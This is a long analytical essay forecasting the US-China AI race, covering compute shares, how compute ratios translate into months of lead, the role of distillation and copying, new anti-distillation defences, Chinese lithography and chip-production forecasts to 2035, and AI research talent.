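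He calls it "completely reasonable" that China could add 50 gigawatts in 2029, equivalent in computing power to about 20 gigawatts of American chips. Those 50 gigawatts would be around half of the 90 to 100 gigawatts he expects the whole world to add that year. A jump to that share from under 10% seems unlikely, so one of the two figures is probably wrong. Which one depends mainly on how fast Chinese chip factories expand.

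### Other countries

If 72% of AI compute is in the US and 10% is in China, the rest of the world has about 18%, and Chinese tenants use part of that. MUFG puts the European Union's share below 5%. That share of Epoch's world total would be less than one million H100-equivalents, fewer than Anthropic was using at the end of 2025.

How much computing power a country would need depends on how close to the frontier it wants to be. Patel says that Anthropic's main training run for Mythos used less than 200 megawatts for about two months. A site of that size costs roughly $2 billion to $3 billion a year. But Anthropic had several gigawatts in total and used most of it for research, including experiments that showed what was worth training. Matching its five gigawatts would cost $50 billion to $75 billion a year in compute alone, at least half of what China's four largest cloud companies are investing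 in 2026.

France, Britain, South Korea and Japan could each pay for 100 to 200 megawatts, which would give a national developer about as much compute as most leading Chinese laboratories have. Mistral, France's best-known AI company, is an obvious candidate. Britain has many talented researchers at Google DeepMind in London, but Google owns the lab and supplies its chips. With enough good researchers and some distillation, any of these countries might produce a model several months to a year behind the frontier. None is likely to lead in 2027, because none of their companies has the revenue to buy gigawatts of compute and none of their governments has shown that it would pay for them.

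The Gulf states come closer to having the money and energy for a frontier-scale project. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* includes Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates among the countries that have staked their AI ambitions on getting more compute. They still depend on American chips, and Epoch warns that a prolonged crisis in the Strait of Hormuz could slow data-centre construction and disrupt Gulf investment in AI. For now they matter mainly as investors and as hosts for data centres. Malaysia is also a host, and CSIS says it had been on track to become the world's third-largest data-centre country by 2026. A host country gains some influence over the companies using its data centres, but those companies decide which models to train.

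Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands have more influence over the race as suppliers than they could as developers. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of EUV lithography machines, which print the most advanced chips, and it gets the machines' mirrors from Carl Zeiss in Germany. TSMC in Taiwan makes most of these chips, and Samsung and SK Hynix in South Korea make much of the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. Japanese companies supply materials and equipment to chip factories. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* points out that some of this equipment and material comes from a single supplier.

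Their output also limits how fast anyone can add computing power. Patel expects ASML to make about 100 EUV machines a year by 2030, and thinks even AI companies with enormous revenues couldn't raise that number quickly. These countries can affect which country leads without having a frontier model of their own. If the Netherlands stopped supplying the factories that make American chips, the ratios in this section would change within a few years.

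## Converting a compute advantage into months of lead

A compute ratio of 16 to 1 and a lag of six or seven months are in different units, so forecasters need a way to turn one into the other. The usual formula is:

lead in months = ln(compute ratio) ÷ monthly growth rate of effective compute

Here "ln" is the natural logarithm, and the compute ratio is the leader's compute divided by the follower's. Researchers often define effective compute as training compute multiplied by the gain in compute efficiency from better algorithms, as Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* explains. A developer that halves the compute it needs for a given result doubles its effective compute with the same chips.

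The formula gives how long ago the leader was where the follower is now. Suppose the leader's effective compute doubles every three months. If the leader has twice as much as the follower, it was at the follower's level three months ago. If it has 16 times as much, it was there a year ago, because 16 is four doublings. Each doubling of the ratio adds three months to the lead, so going from 8 to 16 times the follower's compute adds no more than going from parity to twice as much, although it takes eight times as many extra chips.

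The ratio of two countries' chips approximates the ratio of their effective compute only if their algorithms and data are equally good. Much of the disagreement about Chinese AI is over whether they are.

### The Institute for Progress estimate

The best-known estimate of this kind comes from the Institute for Progress. According to ChinaTalk, the Institute starts from a 16-fold American compute advantage between leading laboratories, with chips rented abroad included in the Chinese total. Based on how capabilities have scaled with compute, it concludes that this advantage alone should produce a lead of about 13 months.

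Those two numbers imply that effective compute grows about 13-fold a year, doubling every three and a quarter months (ln 16 / 13 months ≈ 0.213 a month). Each year, a fourfold increase in training compute and a little over a threefold increase in efficiency would be enough to produce that growth without 13 times as many chips.

The observed lag is only about 6.5 months, half the 13 months that a 16-to-1 compute ratio would imply. At the same growth rate, 6.5 months corresponds to a ratio of 4 to 1, so Chinese developers perform as if they had a quarter of the American laboratories' compute, when they have a sixteenth. Fast-following, meaning all the ways a trailing developer gains from the leader's progress, would then be equivalent to having roughly four times as much compute. 80,000 Hours similarly likens distillation to giving Chinese companies four times as many chips.

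The estimate that fast-following is worth a factor of four depends heavily on the starting ratio. With the 7-fold national ratio, the formula gives a lead of about nine months, only two and a half months longer than the observed lag. If fast-following accounts for that difference, it is worth a factor of just 1.75 (7 ÷ 4), and someone could conclude that copying hardly matters. The laboratory ratio is the better choice here, as it is for forecasting who will automate AI research.

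The growth rate matters about as much. The table shows the lead in months for different ratios at three growth rates. The middle column uses the Institute's implied rate, and the other two use illustrative rates.

| Compute ratio | 5-fold growth a year | 13-fold growth a year | 30-fold growth a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 to 1 | 10.3 | 6.5 | 4.9 |
| 7 to 1 | 14.5 | 9.1 | 6.9 |
| 16 to 1 | 20.7 | 13.0 | 9.8 |
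| 50 to 1 | 29.2 | 18.3 | 13.8 |

A different kind of data gives a rough check on these figures. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates that the training compute needed to reach an already achieved capability level falls 16-fold or 60-fold a year, depending on the averaging method. A follower that has a sixteenth of the leader's compute and triples it every year would match the leader's current model in 8.6 months at the lower rate and 6.4 months at the higher one. These rates come from models that developers built, so they should already include much of what later developers gained by copying. The result is compatible with the observed lag, but it is only weak support because the estimated rate nearly quadruples with the choice of average.

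### How much of this is distillation?

The Institute attributes the whole 6.5 months to distillation. American companies now use more than half of their computing resources for techniques related to reinforcement learning, up from a twentieth in early 2024, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*. In these techniques, a model attempts a task many times and learns from the attempts that succeed, which takes a lot of compute because the model has to find the solutions itself. A follower that uses distillation trains on the finished answers and can skip much of that search.

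The Institute calibrated its estimate of how much a follower saves partly against DeepSeek's experiments with R1. DeepSeek trained smaller Qwen2.5 models on R1's output, a method called distillation. Hindustan Times reports that one small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8% after training on 800,000 examples. Anson Ho's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (Epoch AI, 2026) compares the compute these smaller models needed with what ordinary training would have taken. Distillation reduced the pre-training compute needed by a factor of several on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and by a factor of hundreds or more on the mathematics test MATH.

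The smallest student, with 1.5 billion parameters, kept most of R1's score on MATH (83.9% against 97.3%) but less than half of its score on GPQA (33.8% against 71.5%), so neither result should be treated as a general figure. The experiments also differ from the situation the Institute wants to measure. DeepSeek trained small models on its own large one, with full access to the teacher's reasoning, while a Chinese laboratory that distils Claude is training a large model on whatever a rival lets it see.

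Ho finds little broader evidence. The open model Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training data, but distillation was only part of its training method, so he treats sixfold as an upper bound on distillation's effect. He tentatively concludes that distillation might improve compute efficiency several-fold. This is consistent with the Institute's factor of four, but also with a factor of three, which would be worth five months, or six, which would be worth eight and a half.

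Records of how much copying takes place can't settle the question either. Anthropic found that five Chinese firms had collected more than 180 million messages from its models in five months. *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (Reuters, in The Straits Times) reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents and found that distillation had spread from research into ordinary industrial use. Much of that use is for small models that are cheap to run, which has little to do with the frontier. More data also doesn't guarantee a better model. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* points out that researchers have often seen a student model get worse after training on a particular teacher's outputs.

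Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft, quoted in Hindustan Times, estimates that without distillation a gap of three to six months could almost double, a similar proportion to the Institute's estimate. The Institute (IFP) isn't a neutral party, since it recommends that the US government help companies counter distillation. That is no reason to reject its estimate, but the estimate should have wide error bars.

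The benefit of copying also varies by subject. ChinaTalk reports that MiniMax accounted for about 13 million of the 16 million exchanges in the campaigns Anthropic disclosed in February, and that it concentrated on agentic coding. Alibaba's later and much larger campaign targeted software engineering and long tasks. If copying helps most with programming, the skill that automated AI research needs, then its average benefit across all subjects understates its value in this race.

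### Other ways to follow

ChinaTalk prefers the term "drafting", from cycling, where a rider behind the leader uses less energy to go the same speed. Distillation is one form of drafting. Chinese researchers also read American papers and blog posts to learn which techniques are worth trying. They can also wait to buy new datasets and training environments (simulated tasks used to train models), for which American laboratories pay a premium, because sellers often offer them much more cheaply some months later.

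Sometimes knowing that something can be done is enough to get other labs to pursue it. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* quotes a source who thinks DeepSeek would probably be working on self-driving cars by now if OpenAI had not launched ChatGPT.

Stealing a model would cut the lag almost to zero on the day of the theft, but the thief would have no more chips than before, so the lag would grow again as the leader trained a successor. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* defends a scenario in which China steals both American algorithms and finished models and still trails by three to six months through 2028.

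Because of these other channels, ChinaTalk suspects that fast-following is worth somewhat more than 6.5 months. It also adds two months to China's lag to account for models that American companies hold back. Both adjustments are reasonable, but together they don't fit the Institute's calculation. A true lag of 8.5 months plus at least 6.5 months of fast-following makes at least 15 months, but the calculation attributes only 13 months to compute. At the same growth rate, 15 months would require a compute ratio of about 25 to 1. Either the compute gap between laboratories is larger than 16-fold, effective compute grows more slowly than 13-fold a year, or one of the adjustments is too large.

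### Why copying doesn't overtake

Ho's main argument is that an innovation narrows the gap only if it helps companies with little compute more than companies with a lot. If a new algorithm makes everyone's training twice as efficient, a company with ten times its rival's compute still has ten times the effective compute.

He doubts that shared ideas do this to any great extent. Ideas do spread quickly, and a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. But American laboratories can read Chinese papers as easily as Chinese laboratories can read American ones, and most Chinese models are open. A follower that understood a new method on the day of its release would still need perhaps three months to train a model with it. MiniMax and Zhipu also use much more compute on experiments than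 on final training runs, which they wouldn't need to do if they could just adopt the leaders' findings.

Distillation is the exception, because the leader has no stronger model to copy. Ho thinks it probably narrows a ten-fold compute gap severalfold without closing it. ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, seems to agree about its limits. He banned his AI division from distilling other companies' models. LatePost, a Chinese outlet cited by AI Under Heaven, paraphrases him as saying that distillation could keep closing the gap but would struggle to surpass Claude. According to The Information, another motive for the ban was to avoid angering the White House.

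A follower could still copy its way close to the frontier and then pass the leader with its own idea or supply of chips. CNAS (2026) raises a version of this concern, in which distillation locks in gains for Chinese developers just as AI begins to speed up research. But Ho expects that companies with more compute will then run more copies of the best AI researchers, which could widen the gap in capability even if the ratio of chips stays the same. In the formula, secret algorithms that are twice as efficient add as much to the leader's lead as twice the chips would, which is another three and a quarter months.

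For later years, it is safer to assume that fast-following removes about half of the lead implied by the compute ratio than to subtract a fixed 6.5 months. Under this assumption, a 4-to-1 ratio leaves a lead of a little over three months, and the lead falls to zero only at parity. Subtracting 6.5 months is the same as dividing the ratio by four, which gives absurd results once China gets closer. The two countries would be level at 4 to 1, and at 2 to 1 China would be three months ahead purely by copying a country it had already passed. The two methods agree at 16 to 1 and diverge on either side, so the choice matters most for 2035 and 2045.

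### Has scarcity made Chinese laboratories more efficient?

Fast-following may not account for all of the residual factor of four. Many people think that Chinese developers, short of chips, have learned to do more with each one. American laboratories take DeepSeek's published methods seriously. These include a form of attention, the mechanism by which a model relates parts of a text to each other, that needs less compute. In written testimony to a House committee, Kyle Chan accepts that distillation is a real problem but says it can improve models only to a limited extent and doesn't fully explain Chinese progress.

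*Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be* (2026) goes further, arguing that Chinese laboratories probably would not suffer massively if distillation, or training on a stronger model's outputs, stopped. It describes distillation as a very good way to start teaching a model to reason, but far from the main source of Chinese progress. American companies do something comparable when they pay human experts to solve problems and write down their reasoning. On this view, a Chinese laboratory that lost access to Claude could also turn to human experts, but this would be expensive, and Chinese laboratories have much less revenue than American companies.

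R1 is the strongest evidence for the scarcity argument. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek trained it with about a tenth of the compute OpenAI used for o1. R1 scored three ECI points lower, but at recent rates of progress that gap corresponds to a factor of only about 1.7 in effective compute. That leaves a factor of about six, which is more than the whole residual. However, Epoch calls its figure for o1 a "speculative guesstimate", and DeepSeek already knew that a reasoning model was possible. R1 is also only one model, from a period when everyone was discovering the same large improvement, so it is weak evidence of a lasting advantage.

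The broader record is evidence against the scarcity argument. American companies with plenty of compute developed modern language models based on the Transformer, the design behind nearly all of them. They also produced scaling laws and the first reasoning models. Such advances depend on experiments, which require chips. Ho adds that the richer laboratories probably have the best researchers, since OpenAI and Anthropic pay junior staff about twice as much as DeepSeek does, even after adjusting for the cost of living. He concedes, however, that unproven ideas are cheaper to test in small training runs.

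Scarcity also makes copying more attractive. A former ByteDance researcher told AI Under Heaven that a shortage of chips and good data had led some laboratories to distil Claude instead of building their own infrastructure. Because scarcity encourages both homegrown efficiency and distillation, comparing compute with test scores can't show how much of the residual comes from each. Cutting off distillation would be a better test. If Chinese efficiency is mostly homegrown, the lag should barely change, whereas the Institute's estimate implies that it would eventually double.

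### What the new defences have done so far

American companies began something like that experiment in 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning and use automated classifiers to flag attempts to extract it. Anthropic says early evidence suggests its measures have cut the amount of data distillers collect by 90% to 99%. OpenAI reports that its own testers now recover hidden reasoning less than 1% of the time, down from 54%. Hindustan Times reports that Anthropic might give up 5% to 7% of its revenue as a result of its measures, which suggests the company considers the problem serious. Anthropic also expects attackers to find ways around them.

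These are the companies' own figures, and they describe data, not capability. Epoch AI notes that MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens (pieces of text) from Claude, while about 4 billion are enough to distil R1. For a developer like MiniMax, a 90% cut would leave 10 billion tokens and might do little harm to its models, while a 99% cut would leave one billion and might do a good deal of harm. However, matching a frontier model takes far more data than the R1 experiments did.

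The lag was shrinking before the defences were introduced. In July, NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reported an estimate from Britain's AI Security Institute of four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. ChinaTalk's estimate for December is six to seven months. The two estimates come from different methods, and the difference between them is too small to show that the lag responded to the defences.

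A large response would not be visible yet. A country's best score never falls, so its lag can grow by at most one month per month. Even if Chinese progress had stopped in October, when Anthropic described its strengthened defences, the lag would not reach 13 months until about the end of April 2027. Chinese laboratories are also still releasing models trained partly on data collected earlier.

When a response appears, its cause may be unclear. Tom's Hardware cites reports that DeepSeek is struggling with the new restrictions on reasoning, and that Zhipu has postponed releases because it has less access to advanced chips. The US tightened its rules on renting chips in the same months, so a lag of nine months next year could result from either policy. A projection for 2027 could keep the factor of four as its central case and add a second case in which the defences reduce it to two. In the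 second case, the 16-fold advantage would be equivalent to an 8-fold one, and China would be almost ten months behind.

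## Forecasting China's chip production to 2035

ChinaTalk estimated in April that Chinese-made chips supplied only about a third of China's compute. The United States could in principle cut off the other sources, and China's compute would then be limited to what Chinese factories can make. That limit matters little for 2027, because most of the chips for that year are already on order, but it is the largest unknown in the projection for 2035.

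Even the Chinese-made third depends on foreign suppliers. Patel, in *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world’s compute by 2028*, says China still relies on chips that TSMC unknowingly made for Huawei through front companies, and on memory from Samsung. He expects Chinese factories to start replacing these supplies in 2027 and 2028.

To make an AI chip, a lithography machine first prints circuit patterns on a wafer, a thin disc of silicon. The factory cuts the wafer into dies, pieces that each hold a circuit, and discards those that don't work. A packaging plant then joins the working dies to stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). The step with the least capacity determines how many chips can be made, so a forecast has to cover every step.

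### Lithography machines

China makes its AI chips with deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, the older kind of lithography machine. The best of them are immersion machines, which put water between the lens and the wafer to print finer patterns. A factory can use them to make chips at the 7-nanometre (7 nm) node, a generation of technology that TSMC introduced in 2018, by exposing the same layer of the chip several times. TSMC now makes chips at 2 nm. In March, Patel said that all of China's 7 nm capacity ran on ASML machines.

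China has only just begun to make its own immersion deep-ultraviolet (DUV) chipmaking machines. The Information's *China Begins Mass Production of Homegrown DUV Chip Tools* first reported this in July 2026. A Reuters report the next day, carried by The Straits Times as *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep-ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says*, identified the maker as Aishengna, a little-known state-owned company in Shanghai. Aishengna plans to build about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027 for three Chinese chipmakers: SMIC, Hua Hong and CXMT. Reuters' source said the machine needs more testing and remains far from matching ASML's. Some critical parts still come from Japan, and delays at local suppliers have slowed production, according to TrendForce (2026).

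Five machines is far fewer than the 130 a year that James (2026), in *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*, gives for ASML. It is also far fewer than China has imported in the past. AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* counts about 180 imported DUV machines between 2021 and 2024, or 45 a year. Even the 2027 target would replace less than half of those annual imports. Some Chinese factories can still legally import an older ASML immersion model, so ASML's deliveries will probably matter more than Aishengna's for the next few years.

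Chinese companies do better with the other machines a factory needs. Foreign suppliers still have about three quarters of China's market for chipmaking equipment, but Rhodium Group finds that the five largest local suppliers have been growing by 36% a year while sales by the five largest foreign ones have slipped. Chinese companies are weaker in materials. They supply less than 1% of the photoresist, the light-sensitive coating on the wafer, that DUV machines use, so China would still depend on imports even if it made its own lithography machines.

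### Wafers

SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, could process 1.117 million wafers a month in the third quarter of 2026 and was using 97.3% of that capacity, according to 凤凰网's *中芯国际三季度收入毛利率超指引，净利润环比下降10.6%* (2026). This total is a poor measure of AI chip capacity because it covers every kind of chip SMIC makes, most of them made with much older technology. SMIC also counts in 8-inch wafers. Advanced factories use 12-inch wafers, which have 2.25 times the area, so the comparable figure is about 500,000 a month.

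Even SMIC's "AI-related" sales are mostly of chips that go into AI servers but don't run AI models. Ma (2026), in *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates*, reports that SMIC's co-chief executive credited its record quarter partly to AI demand for power-management chips, specialty memory and controllers.

SMIC's 7 nm capacity is probably about a tenth of its total capacity (calculated below). TSMC's capacity at nodes more advanced than 7 nm is more than 11 times as large as SMIC's 7 nm capacity. Because SMIC's factories are running at nearly full capacity, making more AI chips requires either building new lines or diverting wafers from Huawei's phone chips, which use the same technology.

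### Yield

Yield, the share of dies that work, falls quickly as dies get larger, because a larger die is more likely to contain a defect. In the simplest model, yield equals e^(−defects per cm² × die area in cm²). At 0.25 defects per cm², 78% of 1 cm² phone chips would work, but only 20% of 6.5 cm² AI dies would.

This is why a successful Chinese phone chip is weak evidence about AI chips. TechInsights took apart Huawei's Kirin 9030 phone processor and confirmed that SMIC had made it using only DUV machines, with N+3, a process more advanced than its 7 nm one (*Can China even build data center AI chips?*, 2026). But TechInsights expects N+3 to have low yields for the much larger dies used in data centres, and doubts that it will be commercially viable there. Designers can save some faulty dies by switching off the broken parts, so the simple model is somewhat too pessimistic.

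### Memory and packaging

AI processors sit idle much of the time while data arrives from memory, and HBM shortens that delay. Patel calculates that one stack of the newest HBM moves about 2.5 terabytes a second, while ordinary memory occupying the same length of the chip's edge would move 64 to 128 gigabytes a second, roughly 20 to 40 times less. Replacing HBM with ordinary memory would leave most of the processor idle.

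SK Hynix, Samsung and the American company Micron control the world market for HBM, and export controls bar them from selling it to China. Huawei will need a Chinese supplier once its stockpile runs out. The main candidate is CXMT, which makes DRAM, the memory that HBM is built from. CXMT has raised its share of the world's DRAM capacity from 10% to over 16% since 2024, but its ordinary DRAM is two to three years behind the best. It aimed to start mass production of HBM3, the type Nvidia's H100 uses, in 2026, though Rhodium calls its ability to do so unproven.

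CXMT also has a commercial reason to limit its HBM production. A wafer of HBM stores only a quarter to a third as many bits as a wafer of ordinary DRAM, and ordinary DRAM is scarce and expensive because the foreign companies have moved capacity to HBM. Beijing could push CXMT to make HBM anyway, but the company would give up profitable sales of ordinary DRAM.

Packaging looks like a smaller obstacle. Huawei already puts two dies in one package in its Ascend AI chips, and Patel thinks it can improve faster at packaging than at shrinking transistors. However, data moves more slowly between dies than within one, and more slowly still between packages, so two older dies can't fully replace a better one.

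### From wafers to compute

The steps combine into one formula:

chips a year = wafers a month × 12 × share used for AI × dies per wafer × yield ÷ dies per chip

Rhodium estimates that China could make enough dies for about 1.2 million Ascend chips in 2027 if yields are poor and a quarter of 7 nm capacity goes to AI. If yields reach 50% and half of that capacity goes to AI, output would exceed 6 million chips. The table reconstructs both cases.

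| | Low case | High case |
|---|---|---|
| 7 nm wafers a month | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| Share used for AI chips | 25% | 50% |
| AI wafers a year | 150,000 | 300,000 |
| Dies per wafer | 80 | 80 |
| Yield | 20% | 50% |
| Working dies a year | 2.4 million | 12 million |
| Ascend chips (two dies each) | 1.2 million | 6 million |
| H100-equivalents (0.8 per chip) | 1 million | 4.8 million |

Rhodium gives the shares, the totals and the 50% yield. The 20% yield follows from these figures, because the high case is five times the low one and doubling the share explains only a factor of two, which leaves a factor of 2.5 for yield. The figure of 80 large dies per wafer is a round number, and with it a capacity of about 50,000 wafers a month reproduces Rhodium's totals. The last row assumes that an Ascend chip has 0.8 times the H100's arithmetic performance.

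Rhodium compares this with the 6 million Blackwell chips that Nvidia shipped in the four quarters to the third quarter of 2025. That figure probably counts dies. Each Blackwell package contains two dies and is worth about 2.5 H100-equivalents, so 6 million dies would make 3 million packages, or 7.5 million H100-equivalents. If the figure counted packages, the total would be 15 million H100-equivalents, which is hard to reconcile with Epoch's estimate of about 20 million for all AI chips in the world in spring 2026.

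In the high case, China's output in 2027 is therefore about two thirds of what Nvidia alone was shipping in 2025, and in the low case it is about an eighth. If Nvidia's compute output doubles each year after 2025, it will reach 30 million H100-equivalents in 2027, between six and 30 times China's. Chips from Google, Amazon and AMD would widen the gap, and a shortage of HBM could keep China from reaching even the low case.

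The same method can test Patel's suggestion that China could add 50 gigawatts in 2029, equivalent to 20 gigawatts of American chips. He expects its factories to supply only 5 to 10 gigawatts in 2028. By his figures, a gigawatt of Nvidia's Rubin chips takes 61,000 advanced logic wafers and 170,000 DRAM wafers, so 20 gigawatts would take about 100,000 logic wafers and 280,000 DRAM wafers a month.

That is twice the 7 nm capacity in the table, even before setting aside any wafers for phones, and it assumes the chips are made with TSMC's 3 nm technology. With 7 nm transistors and lower yields, China would need several times as many wafers. Patel allows that foreign chips could supply some of the 50 gigawatts, and they would probably have to supply most of it. Without large purchases from abroad, China's share of new compute is likely to stay low until at least 2030.

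### The EUV prototype

To make much better chips in large numbers, China will probably need EUV machines, which print finer patterns in fewer exposures. It can't buy them, so it is trying to build one. In December 2025, TrendForce (2025) relayed a Reuters report that engineers had finished a prototype early that year. The prototype produced EUV light but had not made a working chip. The government wanted working chips by 2028, but Reuters thought 2030 was more realistic.

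Parts are the main difficulty. According to TechRepublic's *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project'*, the team salvages components from older machines and buys others through middlemen. It is also struggling to match the precision of Zeiss's mirrors. Engineers can learn a lot from a machine built this way, but they can't build 50 of them from salvaged parts.

The reporting since then doesn't suggest that the project is ahead of schedule. In July, Reuters still described the machine as years from production (*China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools*, carried by The Standard). In October, a startup called Langdao Silex showed a 15-watt EUV light source. Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source* notes that some later ASML machines started with 125 to 150 watts, and that even this was far too little for mass production. Langdao also seems to measure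 its light at the source, before the mirrors collect it, which gives a higher figure than measuring it afterward.

The 2028 and 2030 targets are for working chips, and mass production comes much later. Patel says ASML had EUV working to some degree in the early 2010s and needed another five to seven years to get it into mass production. If China took as long, working chips in 2028 would mean mass production in 2033 to 2035, and working chips in 2030 would mean 2035 to 2037.

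### Where the forecasts part

In March 2026, Patel predicted that China would "for sure" have fully domestic DUV machines by 2030. He thought it could be making about 100 a year by then, five times Aishengna's target for 2027, but called this estimate a "shot in the dark". ASML already makes hundreds a year. Patel also expected China to have working EUV machines by 2030, but not to be making them in volume.

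The Chinese government's target for EUV is two years earlier than Patel's date. The investment bank UBS is about as optimistic as Patel about DUV but less optimistic about EUV. TrendForce's *China’s DUV Could Reach High-Volume Production in 2–5 Years* (2026) reports that UBS compares China's current abilities to ASML's in about 2004, roughly 15 years before ASML mass-produced EUV machines.

The AI Futures Project forecasts the latest dates. It matches China's machines to similar ones in ASML's past, then adds the time it took to get from those ASML machines to chip production. For example, it treats the Chinese EUV prototype of 2025 as comparable to ASML's demonstration machines of 2006 or 2008. TSMC began making 5 nm chips with EUV in 2020, 12 to 14 years later, so China would reach the same point in 2037 to 2039. A second method counts from the start of each industry's development effort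 and gives 2038 to 2044.

| Forecast | Domestic DUV | Domestic EUV |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese government target | No date reported | Working chips by 2028 |
| Patel | Fully domestic machines by 2030 | Working machines by 2030; volume around 2035 to 2037 |
| UBS | High-volume production in 2028 to 2031 | Unlikely before 2036 |
| AI Futures Project | Large-scale 7 nm production in 2032 to 2038 | Large-scale 5 nm production in 2037 to 2044 |

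Patel doesn't give a date for EUV in volume, so the table's date is his date for working machines plus ASML's five to seven years.

The forecasts disagree much less when compared on the same milestones. A factory can build DUV machines for years before a chipmaker uses them for its most advanced chips, so Patel and the AI Futures Project could both be right about DUV. Their dates for EUV mass production are only a few years apart.

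The remaining disagreement is about how closely China will repeat ASML's history. ASML spent years finding out what works, for instance trying xenon as the fuel for its light source before changing to tin. China can skip such experiments, and it has former ASML engineers and a government that will pay without expecting a profit. An optimist can therefore compare China's position with ASML's in the early 2010s, when the basic design was settled, rather than in 2006. Langdao's 15-watt light source doesn't show which comparison is right, because ASML's machines had sources of about 10 watts in both 2007 and 2012.

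However, ASML also spent years making its machines reliable, and knowing in advance what works helps less with that. As its partner, TSMC ran real wafers through the machines and reported every fault. Chinese chipmakers have less experience and, until recently, had little interest in domestic lithography machines. One Chinese executive told the Financial Times in 2023 that no chipmaker had dared to switch them on in its factories.

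For DUV, the news about Aishengna supports somewhat earlier dates than the AI Futures Project's. The project's comparison implies that China would start producing a competitive immersion machine in about 2027. Aishengna started production in 2026, though its machine may not be competitive. For EUV, the evidence fits the later dates better, because the prototype had made no chips and still depended on foreign parts. Forecasters can reasonably assume that China will still make most of its AI chips with DUV in 2035 and will have EUV in volume well before 2045.

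### Why the range widens after 2030

Analysts can base forecasts for the next two or three years on what they observe now. SemiAnalysis tracks land purchases, building permits and orders for turbines and chipmaking tools, so a factory that will produce chips in 2028 is mostly visible already. Nobody has placed orders yet for a factory that will open in 2034, and Patel says that by 2035 the error bars get so large that it is hard to make any estimate.

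Compounding widens this uncertainty. If China makes 1.2 million AI chips in 2027 and output grows by 20% a year, it would make about 5 million in 2035. If it makes 6 million in 2027 and output grows by 60% a year, it would make about 260 million in 2035. The gap between the two cases grows from fivefold in 2027 to twelvefold in 2030 and fiftyfold in 2035. Both growth rates are illustrative, and the higher case would require an enormous number of wafers. But industries backed by the Chinese government have often grown faster than outsiders expected.

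Money is unlikely to limit China's chip production. Goldman Sachs forecasts that spending on chipmaking equipment in China will rise from $44.3 billion in 2026 to $60.7 billion in 2028. Dwarkesh Patel, using SemiAnalysis' model, estimates that the tools needed to produce a gigawatt of AI chips a year cost $3 billion to $4 billion. At that price, the forecast spending for 2028 would buy enough tools to produce at least 15 gigawatts a year, if China could buy the same tools as TSMC and used them only for AI chips. China can't buy those tools, so the forecast range depends mainly on how good Chinese tools become and how tightly other countries restrict sales of their own.

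AI could speed up China's work on lithography, which makes the forecast more uncertain. The AI Futures Project points out that EUV machines run on millions of lines of code, which coding agents could help write, and that better simulations could replace some physical experiments. But a forecast that expects AI research to be automated late shouldn't also assume that AI will give Chinese lithography a large boost. If AI takes until 2045 to automate research, it will probably be less help to engineers in the 2030s.

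### Early signs

Deliveries of domestic DUV machines are the easiest figure to check. If Aishengna delivers about 20 in 2027 and 40 or more in 2028, Patel's figure of 100 a year by 2030 becomes believable. If it is still delivering only a handful in 2028, the AI Futures Project's dates become more plausible. Regular use by SMIC on 7 nm wafers would be much stronger evidence than delivery, because a chipmaker can accept a machine to please the government and use it only for undemanding layers. ASML's sales are harder to interpret. China's share of them fell from 19% to 14% between the first and second quarters of 2026, which could reflect domestic substitutes, export controls or the timing of orders.

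Yields are secret, but outsiders can estimate them from the number of Ascend chips that reach customers and the number of wafers SMIC allocates to those chips. A yield near 50% on large 7 nm dies would put China near the top of Rhodium's range. A large AI chip made on N+3 and sold in large numbers would be more surprising, because it would show that China can go past 7 nm without EUV at an affordable cost.

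Problems with China's chip production will probably show up first in HBM. CXMT is targeting mass production in 2026, so it should be clear during 2027 whether it has started shipping. Analysts can check by taking apart new Ascend chips to see who made the memory. If it is still Samsung's, Huawei is using up a stockpile, and its output could fall even while SMIC's is rising.

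## Weighing researchers, electricity and deployment

China is further behind in chips than in any other input. People who expect it to lead eventually usually point to its researchers, its electricity and its ability to deploy AI in factories and firms. China is ahead in each of these by at least one measure. These advantages matter to a forecast only if they can make up for the shortage of chips or help China produce more of them.

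### Where researchers train and work

The most recent large count is Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, published in September 2026. Damien Ma and Binyi Yang traced 10,280 researchers with papers accepted in 2025 at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and compared them with authors from 2022. They treated the country of a researcher's first degree as the country of origin. The table combines figures from Hindustan Times' *The two-horse AI talent race* and The Information's *China Leads U.S. in Top AI Talent, Study Finds*.

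| | China, 2022 | China, 2025 | US, 2022 | US, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracked authors with a first degree from the country | 1,460 | 5,903 | 623 | 1,369 |
| Share of those graduates who work there | 57% | 69% | About 90% | About 90% |
| Share of all tracked authors who work there | 27.1% | 40.6% | 46.4% | 34.2% |

The American share fell while the number of researchers in the US grew. NeurIPS had 9,617 authors in 2022 and 25,677 in 2025. If the tracked authors are typical, the number working in the US roughly doubled, from 4,500 to 8,800, and the number in China quadrupled, from 2,600 to 10,400.

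This is a loose definition of top talent. A conference with 25,000 authors includes many people no frontier laboratory would hire, and the leading American laboratories publish little of their most valuable work. The count is better evidence about the pool that laboratories will recruit from in the 2030s than about their current staff.

The US also relies much more on immigration than China does. Only 34% of the tracked researchers working in the US earned their first degree there, compared with 97% in China. Qian puts the share of top US researchers who come from China at 35.7%, which would be about 1,250 of the 3,500 US researchers in Ma and Yang's sample. If half of them had stayed in China, the US share of tracked researchers would be 28% instead of 34%, and China's would be 47% instead of 41%.

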